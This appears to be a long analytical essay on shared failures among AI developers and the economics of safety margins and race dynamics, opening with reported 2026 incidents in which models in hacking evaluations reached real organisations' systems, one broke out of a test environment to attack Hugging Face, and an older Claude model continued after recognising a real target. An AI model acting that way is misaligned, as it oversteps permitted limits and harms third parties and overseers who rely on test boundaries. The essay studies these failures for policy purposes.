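In 2026, a mistake at one supplier, the security company Irregular, affected four of the largest developers. Irregular tests how well new models can hack by setting them tasks in simulated company networks. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet. In a few runs, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to the systems of real organisations.

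Anthropic discovered its cases because of an unrelated incident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a different test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure prompted the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

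The other companies disclosed their cases later and separately. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had notified it six days earlier, and stressed that the case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Meta confirmed its case the same week, and a spokesperson quoted in Willison (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed its involvement on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google had chosen not to publicise the incidents because its safety measures had worked. Its model had stopped each time once it identified the company as real.

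Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's confirmation, attributes all disclosures up to then to a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed this for all four companies. Irregular traces the issue to one test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, but unintended internet access is common to both accounts.

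A single fault caused the failures at all four developers, but they were announced one after another. Counting the announcements as they appeared would have made failures at single developers look frequent and the links between them look weak. Separate disclosure can therefore hide a common cause for weeks, even when the supplier and its customers already know of it.

The fault also went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular detected it, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach. This was partly because it appeared so rarely. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the logs were already full of simulated attacks. A rival's disclosure of a different problem led to the fault's discovery.

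The discovery also interrupted safety testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and Irregular paused the tests in which OpenAI's incident had occurred. A developer with no other tester would have had to delay its next model or release it with less testing. In that sense, the developers briefly lost part of the same safeguard at the same time, although their services to customers continued as normal.

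The consequences differed because the models behaved differently. One older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one and Google's model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the incidents were not a planned comparison. Still, the difference suggests that a developer's own training can limit the damage from a fault it shares with its rivals.

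A second tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem that summer. It had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and in late July models from two developers acted outside the permitted area. OpenAI reports that its model was responsible for two of the 19 events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the Institute's testing. According to OpenAI, the Institute thinks unclear instructions on how the models could use the internet may have contributed. Both developers' models were working under the Institute's rules, so one gap in those rules could affect both.

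### Shared chips and data centres

Developers also depend on a small number of companies for chips and data centres. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that customers can reach it through Anthropic itself or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. This variety protects Anthropic against a fault in one kind of chip, but not against a flaw in Claude, which is the same model on all of them. Using several kinds of chip also takes extra work, because each needs its own adjustments and Anthropic has to check every infrastructure change on all of them.

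A developer that spreads its work across several suppliers is less likely to fail completely, but doing so can create new links between developers. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini, which also runs on Google's chips. A serious fault in those chips or in Google's data centres could interrupt Gemini and reduce Claude's capacity on the same day. A customer who keeps Claude as a backup for Gemini would be less well protected than if the two shared no supplier. The loss of protection depends on how much of Claude's work runs on Google's machines and how much spare capacity Anthropic's other suppliers have.

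### Why the size of β remains unknown

The most direct way to estimate β would be to count severe failures at all developers and see how many had a common cause, but joint failures are too rare for this. In the three-developer example, with β at 10%, all three fail together about once in 500 years. The chance of ten years without a joint failure is then 98%, compared with almost 100% if failures are independent, so we could not tell the two cases apart from such a record. We would need about 1,500 years of records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure.

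The other measures do not convert into a probability of joint catastrophe. If two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, that does not make β 60%, because the figure covers only questions that both models failed, and a wrong exam answer is very different from a severe failure at a company. The Irregular case was a real common cause, but it is one event, and it did not put any developer out of service.

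The first premise needs only a weak link, however, since a common cause behind one failure in 2,500 is enough to double the chance of joint failure. Because so few suppliers and testers serve the leading developers, the true share is unlikely to be smaller than that. But the risk depends heavily on the size of the share, β. The evidence so far is compatible with a β of 1%, which would mean all three developers fail in the same year about once in 5,000 years, and with a β of 50%, which would mean they do so about once in a century.

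## What a reserve is worth to its owner and to everyone else

Knowing β would tell us how often developers fail together, but not how much reserve they choose to hold. That depends on what a reserve costs and what it brings in. A developer that considers only its own accounts will keep a reserve if

yearly cost < yearly probability of need × (loss avoided + revenue earned)

A reserve spares the developer losses it would otherwise bear and earns it extra income from customers whom nobody else can serve. The benefit to society includes the losses everyone avoids, but excludes the extra income because that money is a transfer from customers to the developer.

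In the three-developer example, the chance that all three fail together is about 0.2% a year. Suppose one of them could keep a fallback model for $40 million a year, and this would halve the damage from a joint failure. Without it, a joint failure costs society $100 billion, of which the developer bears $10 billion (all these figures are invented). The fallback model would save society $50 billion about once in 500 years, or an average of $100 million a year. It would save the developer $5 billion each time, or an average of $10 million a year. Keeping the model would therefore give society a net gain of $60 million a year but lose the developer $30 million, so the developer doesn't keep one.

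That choice is a mistake for society only if the social loss is as large as the example assumes. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, argue that whole economies adapt much better than single companies because they have more substitutes. If customers could manage with older software and their own staff, a joint failure might cost society $40 billion instead of $100 billion. Halving the expected loss would then be worth $40 million a year, the same as the cost of the fallback model, so society would lose nothing by going without it.

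### Failures that hit one developer alone

The calculation so far ignores failures at this developer alone, which are nine times as likely as joint failures in the example (1.8% a year). If such a failure costs the developer $4 billion, mostly because customers leave for its rivals, and the fallback model halves this loss too, the model saves another $36 million a year on average. With the $10 million from joint failures, the total is $46 million a year, which is more than the model costs. The model pays for itself whenever a failure at this developer alone would cost it more than about $3.3 billion.

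When one developer fails alone, society loses much less than the developer does, because the customers who leave find service elsewhere. If society's loss is $1 billion, the fallback model saves it $9 million a year in single failures and $100 million a year in joint ones. On these figures, the second premise, that a margin pays off mainly when many developers fail together, is true for society but not for the owner. This helps the public, because a developer may buy a fallback model to keep its customers through single failures and so provide the protection that everyone needs in a joint one.

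However, the developer may find cheaper protection that works only in ordinary failures. For example, it could pay a rival $20 million a year to take over its traffic during failures. If this agreement saves the developer the same $36 million, it is a better bargain than the fallback model, but it is useless when the rival fails too. Once the developer has the agreement, adding the fallback model would bring in only the $10 million from joint failures.

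### What the last working service can earn

The best case for the market is that a reserve makes its owner the only seller in a joint failure. Customers compete for the little capacity that still works, and its price rises until only those who need it most are willing to pay. This gives the owner extra income, called scarcity revenue. In the example, earning $15 billion in scarcity revenue during a joint failure would be worth $30 million a year. Added to the $10 million from the avoided loss, this exactly covers the cost of the fallback model. The reserve saves other people $45 billion, so its owner needs to collect only a third of that to break even.

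Even so, $15 billion is a lot to earn in an emergency. A company with Anthropic's forecast 2026 revenue of $53 billion takes in about $4.4 billion a month. If the joint failure lasted a month, the company would have to earn more than three times its usual income on top of that income. Some of the $15 billion could come later, from customers who stay after the rivals recover. But governments may cap prices in a crisis, as they often do in electricity markets.

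Customers could instead pay in advance. If 3,000 businesses each paid $10,000 a year for guaranteed access, they would cover the missing $30 million without emergency prices. Advance payment also suits a developer that cannot wait centuries for a joint failure to recover its money. A developer that keeps the fallback model for 20 years has a 96% chance of never needing it in a joint failure. Investors with many holdings may accept those odds, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not.

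Scarcity revenue also depends on what rivals do. Suppose a sole survivor would earn $20 billion from scarcity, two survivors would earn $5 billion each, and three would earn nothing because there would be no shortage. Suppose also that each further fallback model halves the remaining social loss. Every model still costs $40 million a year.

| Fallback model added | Yearly value to society | Yearly value to its owner |
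|---|---|---|
| First | $100m | $50m |
| Second | $50m | $20m |
| Third | $25m | $10m |

Society would want two of the developers to keep fallback models, but only one has a reason to. The second model is worth more to society than it costs, but its value to its owner is less than its cost, because competition between the two survivors lowers the price and lets customers keep more of the benefit. The fall in revenue alone does not prove that the market has failed, since the second model is also worth less to society than the first.

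Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, derived a similar result from a model of suppliers that must choose their capacity before they know what customers will want or what production will cost. Buyers can order in advance or wait and buy on the spot market, where prices reflect conditions on the day. Every shock hits all firms equally, so the model describes joint events and not one firm's bad luck. More capacity makes production cheaper, which lowers the spot price. In words, a supplier adds capacity until

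cost of one more unit = expected saving in production costs − expected income lost through lower spot prices

A planner acting for society would ignore the last term, because suppliers lose exactly what buyers save. The planner would therefore build more than the suppliers do, though not enough for every contingency. This gap exists even if disasters never happen, and even though the firms in the model are neither short-sighted nor risk-averse. When Capponi and colleagues added rare, large shocks, each supplier served its closest customers at higher margins and left other customers unserved.

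The gap narrows if there are more suppliers, if their products are easier to substitute, or if buyers order more in advance. In the model, buyers order ahead only enough to cover the lowest possible demand, because suppliers expect to earn as much on the spot market and so offer no discount for advance orders. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge forces that could raise investment. For example, a firm may hold spare capacity to discourage new competitors, and customers who fear shortages may pay more for a reliable supplier.

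None of this income rewards a developer for preventing a joint failure. If one developer finds a flaw in the software library that all three use and warns the others in time, there is no shortage and nobody pays extra. Customers could pay for such work in advance, but each would benefit whether or not it paid. In the most extreme case, an AI disaster kills the customers or destroys the economy, so prices after the event cannot reward anyone for having been careful, however valuable the caution was.

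### People who are not customers

Scarcity revenue can only come from people who buy the service. Suppose four fifths of the $45 billion saved in the example goes to people who don't buy it, such as a clinic's patients. The service is then worth only $9 billion to its customers, so a survivor that charged them that full amount would still fall short of the $15 billion it needs.

One reply is that the harm gets back to the developer through a chain of contracts. Patients avoid a clinic that keeps cancelling appointments, so the clinic has a reason to pay for reliable AI on their behalf. This can work for people who deal with the developer's customers, but not for strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that harm customers from those that harm third parties. Its examples are a coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's main system and a model that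 escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The victims of those crimes may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere as a customer could.

Kolt, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that AI companies have little reason to guard against rare, extreme harms because they do not bear the harms that are spread across society. This is a sound account of incentives, but Kolt's evidence about behaviour was indirect. For instance, Kolt noted that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, which shows what researchers chose to study but doesn't measure how much reserve companies held.

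### Damages larger than a company can pay

Courts can make a developer pay strangers for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to consider them. But a company can't lose more than it has, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because others would bear most of it.

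In Shavell's model, care costs x and reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). Society wants the smallest possible total of

x + p(x) × harm

A company that is indifferent to risk, and liable for any harm it causes, makes this total as small as possible instead:

x + p(x) × the smaller of its assets and the harm

The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and with very few it takes none.

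Shavell assumes that accidents have a fixed size and that care only makes them rarer. The problem can be worse for a reserve that limits the damage. Suppose for simplicity that the whole $100 billion is harm to others and that one developer must pay for all of it. If the developer has $40 billion, the fallback model saves it nothing, because a joint failure ruins it whether the damage is $100 billion or, with the fallback, $50 billion. The developer needs more than $70 billion in assets before the reserve is worth $40 million a year to it. Extra testing that cost the same and halved the probability of the failure would pay for itself with assets of only $40 billion. Liability beyond a company's means therefore favours prevention over reserves, whereas scarcity revenue favours reserves.

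The legal rule also changes the incentive. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for an accident. If courts treated keeping the fallback model as part of reasonable care, doing so would eliminate the developer's liability, and the $40 million would be worth spending for any developer with more than $20 billion. This agrees with Shavell's finding that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, where a company pays however careful it was. But negligence requires courts to determine what reasonable care was, which is difficult for a kind of failure that has never happened.

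One objection is that the largest developers, particularly those with a rich parent company such as Google, can afford very large damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, accepts that for firms with considerable assets the problem matters only in large catastrophes, but joint failures like the one in the example are large catastrophes. The article also cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose. That limit is lower still for a developer that expects a government rescue.

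Another objection, from the economist Randolph Beard, is that precautions cost a company less than they appear to, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on them would otherwise have gone to its creditors, including its victims. For rare failures this discount is tiny. If the chance of ruin is 0.2% a year, a $40 million precaution is only about $80,000 cheaper. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered whether the law should require companies to hold more assets or buy insurance. Such requirements could also shut out some firms with few assets.

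### Relying on other people's reserves

A developer gains little from a rival's spare machines, because its own customers switch to the rival to use them. Free-riding, or benefiting from something without helping to pay for it, is therefore more likely among the businesses that depend on a service than among its competitors. A company that trusts its supplier to keep running may not arrange a second one. AI developers are in the same position when they buy chips and computing power.

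Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, studied this in an economy where each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers of each. A supply relationship works with probability x. If r is the share of firms that can produce, then in a very long supply chain

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here xr is the chance that a given supplier can produce and that the relationship with it works. The inner bracket therefore gives the chance that all n suppliers of one input fail, and the power m is there because the firm needs every input. With two inputs and two suppliers of each, the share of firms that can produce falls abruptly from about 79% to almost zero when x drops below about 84%.

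In Elliott and colleagues' model, firms can pay to make their supply relationships more reliable, but a firm whose suppliers are very dependable can free-ride and spend less. For a range of costs and profits, firms invest only enough to hold the network at the edge of collapse. The network copes well with breakdowns in individual relationships, but a small shock to all of them brings production down. A planner would always invest a little more, which would prevent the collapse. Working firms in the model already earn higher profits when fewer others work, but this scarcity revenue is not enough to keep the network away from that edge.

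When production is profitable enough, firms in the model invest enough to stay clear of the threshold, but this may still be less than society would want. The model has a vast number of small firms and long chains of specialised suppliers, so it applies better to the industries that supply AI developers than to competition among the developers themselves.

Developers can free-ride more easily on one another's knowledge. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find an unrelated fault in its own tests.

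### Safety that customers cannot see

A developer could recover the cost of extra caution by charging more, but only if customers can tell that it is more cautious. When failures are rare, customers learn little from a developer's record. Suppose one developer has a 2% yearly chance of a severe failure and a more careful rival has a 1% chance. After ten years, the first has an 82% chance of a clean record and the second has a 90% chance. Most of the time, customers will see two clean records and choose the cheaper service.

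According to economic research reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the efficient level. When customers can judge safety and the products are close substitutes, firms may even take too much care as they compete for each other's customers. Large customers can demand independent audits, and a developer can promise compensation if its service fails. This promise is a believable sign of care because it costs a careful developer less. But in a joint failure, every customer claims at once, and the developer may be unable to pay.

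Reputation can partly replace direct knowledge of safety. A company that expects to sell for decades has a reason not to risk its good name for one year's savings. The same research finds that this incentive weakens as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. Reputation also works poorly when firms fail together, because customers have no unaffected rival to compare them with and each firm can blame the common cause.

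An accident at one company can also damage all its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, could harm the whole industry's reputation. This gives developers a reason to help one another avoid accidents. Suppose a $50 million research project would spare each of the three developers $30 million in expected losses. None would fund it alone, but all would gain if they split the cost. A developer that already had the results would do better to share them than to risk losing customers because of a rival's accident.

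That reasoning depends on whom customers blame. The jump in searches for Claude during a ChatGPT outage suggests that customers treat an outage as one company's problem and switch to another. A developer that knows how to avoid outages therefore has little reason to tell its rivals. If a model helped someone commit a mass murder, customers and governments might turn against all similar models, and developers would have a much stronger reason to share what they know about prevention. Even then, each developer would prefer that another paid for the research.

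### When private investment is enough

These gaps affect some margins more than others. Owners' incentives come closest to what society needs for spare machines that keep a service running through ordinary outages, because customers notice outages, bear much of the harm themselves and can pay in advance for guaranteed service. Incentives fall furthest short for months of extra testing to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers. Customers cannot easily observe the benefit, the damages could exceed what the developer owns, and preventing the disaster creates no shortage from which the developer could profit. The third premise, that owners receive only part of a margin's payoff, is therefore a much bigger problem for caution than for spare capacity.

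The size of the gap also depends on what the margin costs. In the original example, the fallback model is worth $10 million a year to the developer and $100 million to society. The developer would keep it without outside help if it cost $8 million, and at $120 million it would not be worth having even for society as a whole. The market fails to provide a worthwhile reserve only when the cost lies between the two values. Scarcity revenue, advance contracts and liability can narrow that range by raising what the reserve is worth to its owner.

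## How rivalry changes the amount of caution

The fourth premise is that a developer loses more by keeping a safety margin when it has rivals. If it spends two more months on testing, for example, they can win its customers in the meantime. Economists have studied this with formal models of a race, in which each firm weighs the prize for winning against the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The models of AI races build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In most of them, rivals are less cautious than they would be if they decided together. The models give different results on whether adding rivals reduces caution further, and in one of them rivalry can also make firms wait.

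### The least cautious developer sets the level

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models N developers who each choose how loosely to restrict their own technology. A higher value of x means fewer restrictions, which gives a stronger product but a smaller safety margin. Beyond some threshold, the technology causes a disaster for everyone. The threshold is the same for all developers, but nobody knows where it is. F(x) is the probability that a developer who chooses x has crossed it. The only drawback of restrictions is that they make a developer less competitive.

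A disaster costs every developer 1, winning is worth π to the winner, and losing is worth 0. Developer i then expects

[1 − F(x_max)] · (x_i^α / Σx_j^α) · π_i − F(x_max)

This is the chance that no disaster happens, times the developer's chance of winning, times what winning is worth to it, minus the chance of a disaster. The chance of a disaster depends only on x_max, the loosest choice any developer makes. The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. When α is close to zero, all developers have almost the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest developer almost always wins.

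Suppose one developer is stricter than its loosest rival. Loosening its restrictions to match raises its chance of winning without adding danger, because the loosest developer already sets the danger level. Every developer therefore matches the loosest one, even those that care little about winning. Loosening beyond that point raises the danger for everyone, including the developer that does it. The developer that values winning most will accept the most danger, so its preferences alone determine where the loosening stops.

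If every other developer has dropped all restrictions, one developer's restraint makes nobody safer, so a complete lack of caution can always persist. Polborn concentrates on the safest outcome that no developer wants to depart from, arguing that developers would naturally settle there. His results on the number of rivals therefore apply to the best case.

For developers to stay at a given level, it must be true that

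(N − 1)απ / (N(N + π)) ≤ the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions loosen by 1%

The left side measures the temptation to loosen a little more. The table gives its value for α = 2 and π = 0.5, meaning winning is worth half as much as avoiding disaster. The last column shows the chance of disaster in the safest outcome if danger rises in proportion to x.

| Number of developers | Temptation to loosen | Chance of disaster |
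|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 8% |

A single developer has nobody to beat and would take no risk. A second developer creates the incentive to loosen safety margins, and further developers weaken it. With two equal developers, loosening margins by 1% raises a developer's chance of winning by half a percentage point. With ten, it adds less than a fifth of a point, because the developer still has nine others to beat. The developer's loss from a disaster hardly changes, since it loses everything however many others do too. Pollution differs in that each factory suffers a smaller part of its own pollution as more factories share a river.

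Polborn's result assumes that winning is worth no more than avoiding disaster, which seems a mild condition. How decisive a lead is matters more than the number of rivals. If winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding disaster, two developers face a 7% chance of disaster when α, which measures how decisive a lead is, equals 3, and a 42% chance when it equals 30.

When a lead is decisive, having more developers also helps less than the condition suggests, because the condition only rules out gains from small changes. For ten developers with α = 30, it gives a 21% chance of disaster. But at that level, any one of them would gain by loosening its restrictions by a tenth at once, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%. Such large changes remain worthwhile until the chance of disaster reaches about 34%.

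### A catastrophe too large to matter

In Polborn's model, developers are more careful when a disaster would be worse. Doubling the damage from a disaster lowers its probability from 17% to 10% for the two developers in the table. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

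Tan's model has two players, and whoever releases first ends the race. Releasing costs I. With probability q the system is safe and is worth V, all of which goes to the first player in the simplest version. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The two players expect

first: qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: −(1 − q)D

Going first is better whenever qV is greater than I. The catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison because both players suffer it equally. However, the system is worth releasing in its own right only if qV > I + (1 − q)D. When qV is between these two thresholds, a player releases a system it expects to lose money on, because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

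Suppose that q is 90% and releasing costs $10 billion (invented figures). Each player wants to go first if the system is worth more than $11 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion, releasing is worthwhile in itself only if the system is worth more than $22 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $1,000 billion, that threshold rises to $122 billion, but players still want to go first above $11 billion. The larger catastrophe widens the range of system values for which they race at a loss. With the larger catastrophe and a system worth $50 billion, the first player expects to lose $65 billion and the second $100 billion.

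This result depends on each player being certain that the other will release if it does not. If the rival might instead hold back for good, waiting could avoid the catastrophe altogether, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. With a 10% chance that the rival holds back and D at $1,000 billion, the value at which a player prefers to go first doubles to $22 billion, and it keeps rising as D grows. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the cost of a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

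The players may also disagree about who is safer. If a player believes its system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it will see going first as a way to protect the world, and the benefit it sees grows with D. In the $1,000 billion example, a player that thinks its system is just two percentage points more likely to be safe would want to release first even if the system were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They cannot all be the safest, so at least some developers that race for this reason would make the world less safe.

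### Going first or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two developers over two periods and, unlike Tan's model, lets them learn from each other. Each developer's AI model may be dangerous, and the two risks are correlated. If a developer releases its model in the first period, everyone finds out whether it is dangerous, and the developer withdraws it if it is. A developer can instead wait and test privately. These tests never flag a safe model as dangerous but may miss a dangerous one. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

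Suppose a safe model earns $10 billion per period from the whole market, a dangerous one costs its owner $5 billion in damages, and each model has a 70% chance of being dangerous (invented figures). A developer that releases alone in the first period then has an average first-period loss of $0.5 billion (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5). If both release, they split the market and the damages, so each loses an average of $0.25 billion. If the tests are perfect, the two developers together do best by waiting, because they would learn nothing from an early release that they would not learn from the tests.

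Suppose the developer that goes first keeps 70% of the market in the second period, compared with 50% if both had waited. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $2 billion, but only if both models are safe. If the rival's model is dangerous, the tests keep it off the market and the developer gets every customer whether or not it went first. The gain from going first is therefore $2 billion times the chance that both models are safe, and correlation raises that chance.

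| Correlation between the risks | Chance that both models are safe | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | $0.18bn | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | $0.39bn | Each releases only if it expects the other to |
| 1 | 30% | $0.60bn | Both release early |

With no correlation, the gain is less than the loss, even when the developers share the loss. With perfect correlation, the gain exceeds the full $0.5 billion loss, so each developer releases regardless of what the other does, and each ends up $0.25 billion worse off than if both had waited. At intermediate correlations, fear of missing out can start a race that neither developer wanted.

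This effect of correlation is small when danger is rare. If each of two models had a 2% chance of being dangerous, both would be safe 96% of the time without correlation and 98% of the time with perfect correlation, so perfect correlation would raise the gain from going first by only 2%. The advantage of going first would still encourage an early release, with or without correlation.

Correlation can also make developers wait. If the risks are perfectly correlated and the tests are imperfect, a developer can learn whether its own model is dangerous by watching a rival release first and take the risk. In the example, suppose the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and the first developer keeps only 55% of the market. A developer that goes first alone expects to earn $1.15 billion over the two periods, while the one that waits expects $1.35 billion. If neither goes first, each expects $1.17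 billion. Neither wants to go first, although together they would earn $2.5 billion if one did, instead of $2.3 billion.

Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much of the market the first developer to release keeps and how likely danger is. Choi and colleagues analyze the case where a dangerous model costs its owner as much as a safe one earns in a period. If the chance of danger is 60%, developers may release too early when the first one keeps more than 75% of the market, and may wait too long when it keeps less. If the chance of danger is above about 73%, nobody releases early, whether or not the developers compete. More correlation generally strengthens whichever effect is already stronger. Better tests have mixed effects, since they make waiting more attractive to each developer but also make early release less useful to the two together.

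"Too long" here means too long to maximize the developers' joint profit. If a disaster would mostly harm other people and the two periods matter about equally, society may prefer that neither developer releases early. In that case, waiting for a rival improves welfare, and rivalry has increased caution, contrary to the fourth premise. But this depends on someone being able to withdraw a dangerous model after one period. If nobody can reverse the disaster, the second developer can't use what it learns from it.

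### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Restrictions use no resources in Polborn's 2025 model, but safety work takes people and computing power that a developer could use to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety work lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

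A plausible reason is that a firm benefits from its own safety work mainly if it wins. Suppose two equal firms split an industry's 60,000 chips. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning and benefiting from its safety work. If six firms have 10,000 chips each, that chance falls to one in six, and the other five are more likely to finish before a firm that slows down. A firm that prefers speed in this situation does so because it expects another firm's product to determine the outcome, not because it is careless about its own.

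The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good, given the risk of catastrophe, but races anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This resembles Tan's result, but here firms come to race despite the expected harm because there are too many of them.

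Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it has two opposing effects on safety. Each firm can do more safety work without slowing down, but it also faces faster rivals and so has more reason to speed up. Extra resources make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if there are few firms, but more likely if the number of firms exceeds the same critical number. A shortage of chips could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two firms more dangerous. The critical number depends on values in the model that nobody has measured for real developers, so it is unclear whether today's AI industry is above or below it.

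Gan (2026) models a similar choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, their race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. Safety spending alone helps much less. If racing developers each devoted a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance would still be 54%.

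The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of real risk. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the advantage of arriving early at the level that would make them do so. At that pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for harm to rivals account for only about 0.0075 of the reduction a developer gives up by not waiting, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place. The calculation shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but doesn't establish that rivalry is that strong.

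### Why the models disagree about the number of rivals

Polborn has worked on both a model in which more rivals make developers safer and one in which they make a catastrophe more likely. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about resources. In his 2025 model, a new developer takes nothing from the existing ones. In the other, developers share a fixed pool of resources, so each newcomer leaves the others with less to divide between speed and safety.

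The models also differ in how the dangers from different developers combine. Polborn's 2025 model has one threshold for everybody. If the developer with the loosest restrictions hasn't crossed it, nobody has, and a tenth developer with the same restrictions adds no danger. In the beta-factor model's terms, β is 100%. If each developer could instead cause a disaster independently, and they kept the restrictions in the table, two developers with a 17% chance each would have a 31% chance of at least one disaster. Ten developers with an 8% chance each would have a chance of more than 50%, even though each of them is more cautious. This calculation holds behaviour fixed, and developers facing such odds might choose differently.

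In Gan's model, the effect of adding developers depends on whether each one brings a danger of its own. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, each newcomer makes the others race harder, because each is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. If each newcomer adds danger, developers may individually slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

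The assumptions also affect what a single developer can achieve by slowing down. In Polborn's 2025 model, slowing down achieves nothing if any rival is no more cautious than before. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown. In the model with a fixed pool, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety work leads its competitors to slow down, and all of them can gain.

The disagreement between the two models matters little when the number of rivals rises from two to three, because developers' temptation to loosen falls only from 0.20 to 0.19 in Polborn's model. It matters more in a field of ten. If mergers reduced ten developers to three, each would become less cautious in Polborn's model but more cautious in a race for a fixed pool.

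One way to help decide between the models is to observe what each developer does when a rival enters or leaves. If rivals divide a fixed pool, a new competitor should lead the existing ones to cut testing time per release and the share of computing power they devote to safety. If Polborn's 2025 model is right, both should hold steady or rise once there are at least two developers. Simply comparing developers before and after a rival enters would be misleading, because new rivals tend to appear when the technology is improving quickly, which itself changes testing. A rival that entered only one line of business, such as coding agents, would provide a better test, because researchers could compare the developers' caution there with their caution in other products.

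If danger has one threshold for everyone, models from developers with the same level of ability and restraint should nearly always cross it together. Models from Anthropic and Google reacted differently in the Irregular tests, but this is only weak evidence against a single threshold, because the models were not equally capable and there were few incidents.

### Customers who want safety

In all the race models described here, a developer gives something up by being careful. But if customers prefer safer products, caution can win sales, and rivalry then increases caution. Suppose a developer that spends a second month testing loses 2% of its sales to faster rivals but gains 3% from customers who want fewer errors. Under competition, it has a reason to test for the second month. If a third month would lose it another 2% and gain only 1%, it stops after two. It would test for longer if more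 customers noticed errors, and for less time if more customers wanted the newest model.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in quality. A coding agent that deletes fewer files by mistake is both safer and better. Fierce competition should therefore lead firms to invest considerably in safety against many kinds of accident. The article finds the opposite for catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. These stories show that rushing happens, but not how common it is or whether rivalry caused it.

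The objection is therefore strongest for faults that customers meet often. Some of the work on these faults may also protect against a joint failure, for instance if testing for everyday errors uncovers a flaw in software that all developers use. But a developer has no commercial reason to keep testing once customers stop noticing the difference, and they stop noticing long before testing reaches a fault that appears once in 500 years.

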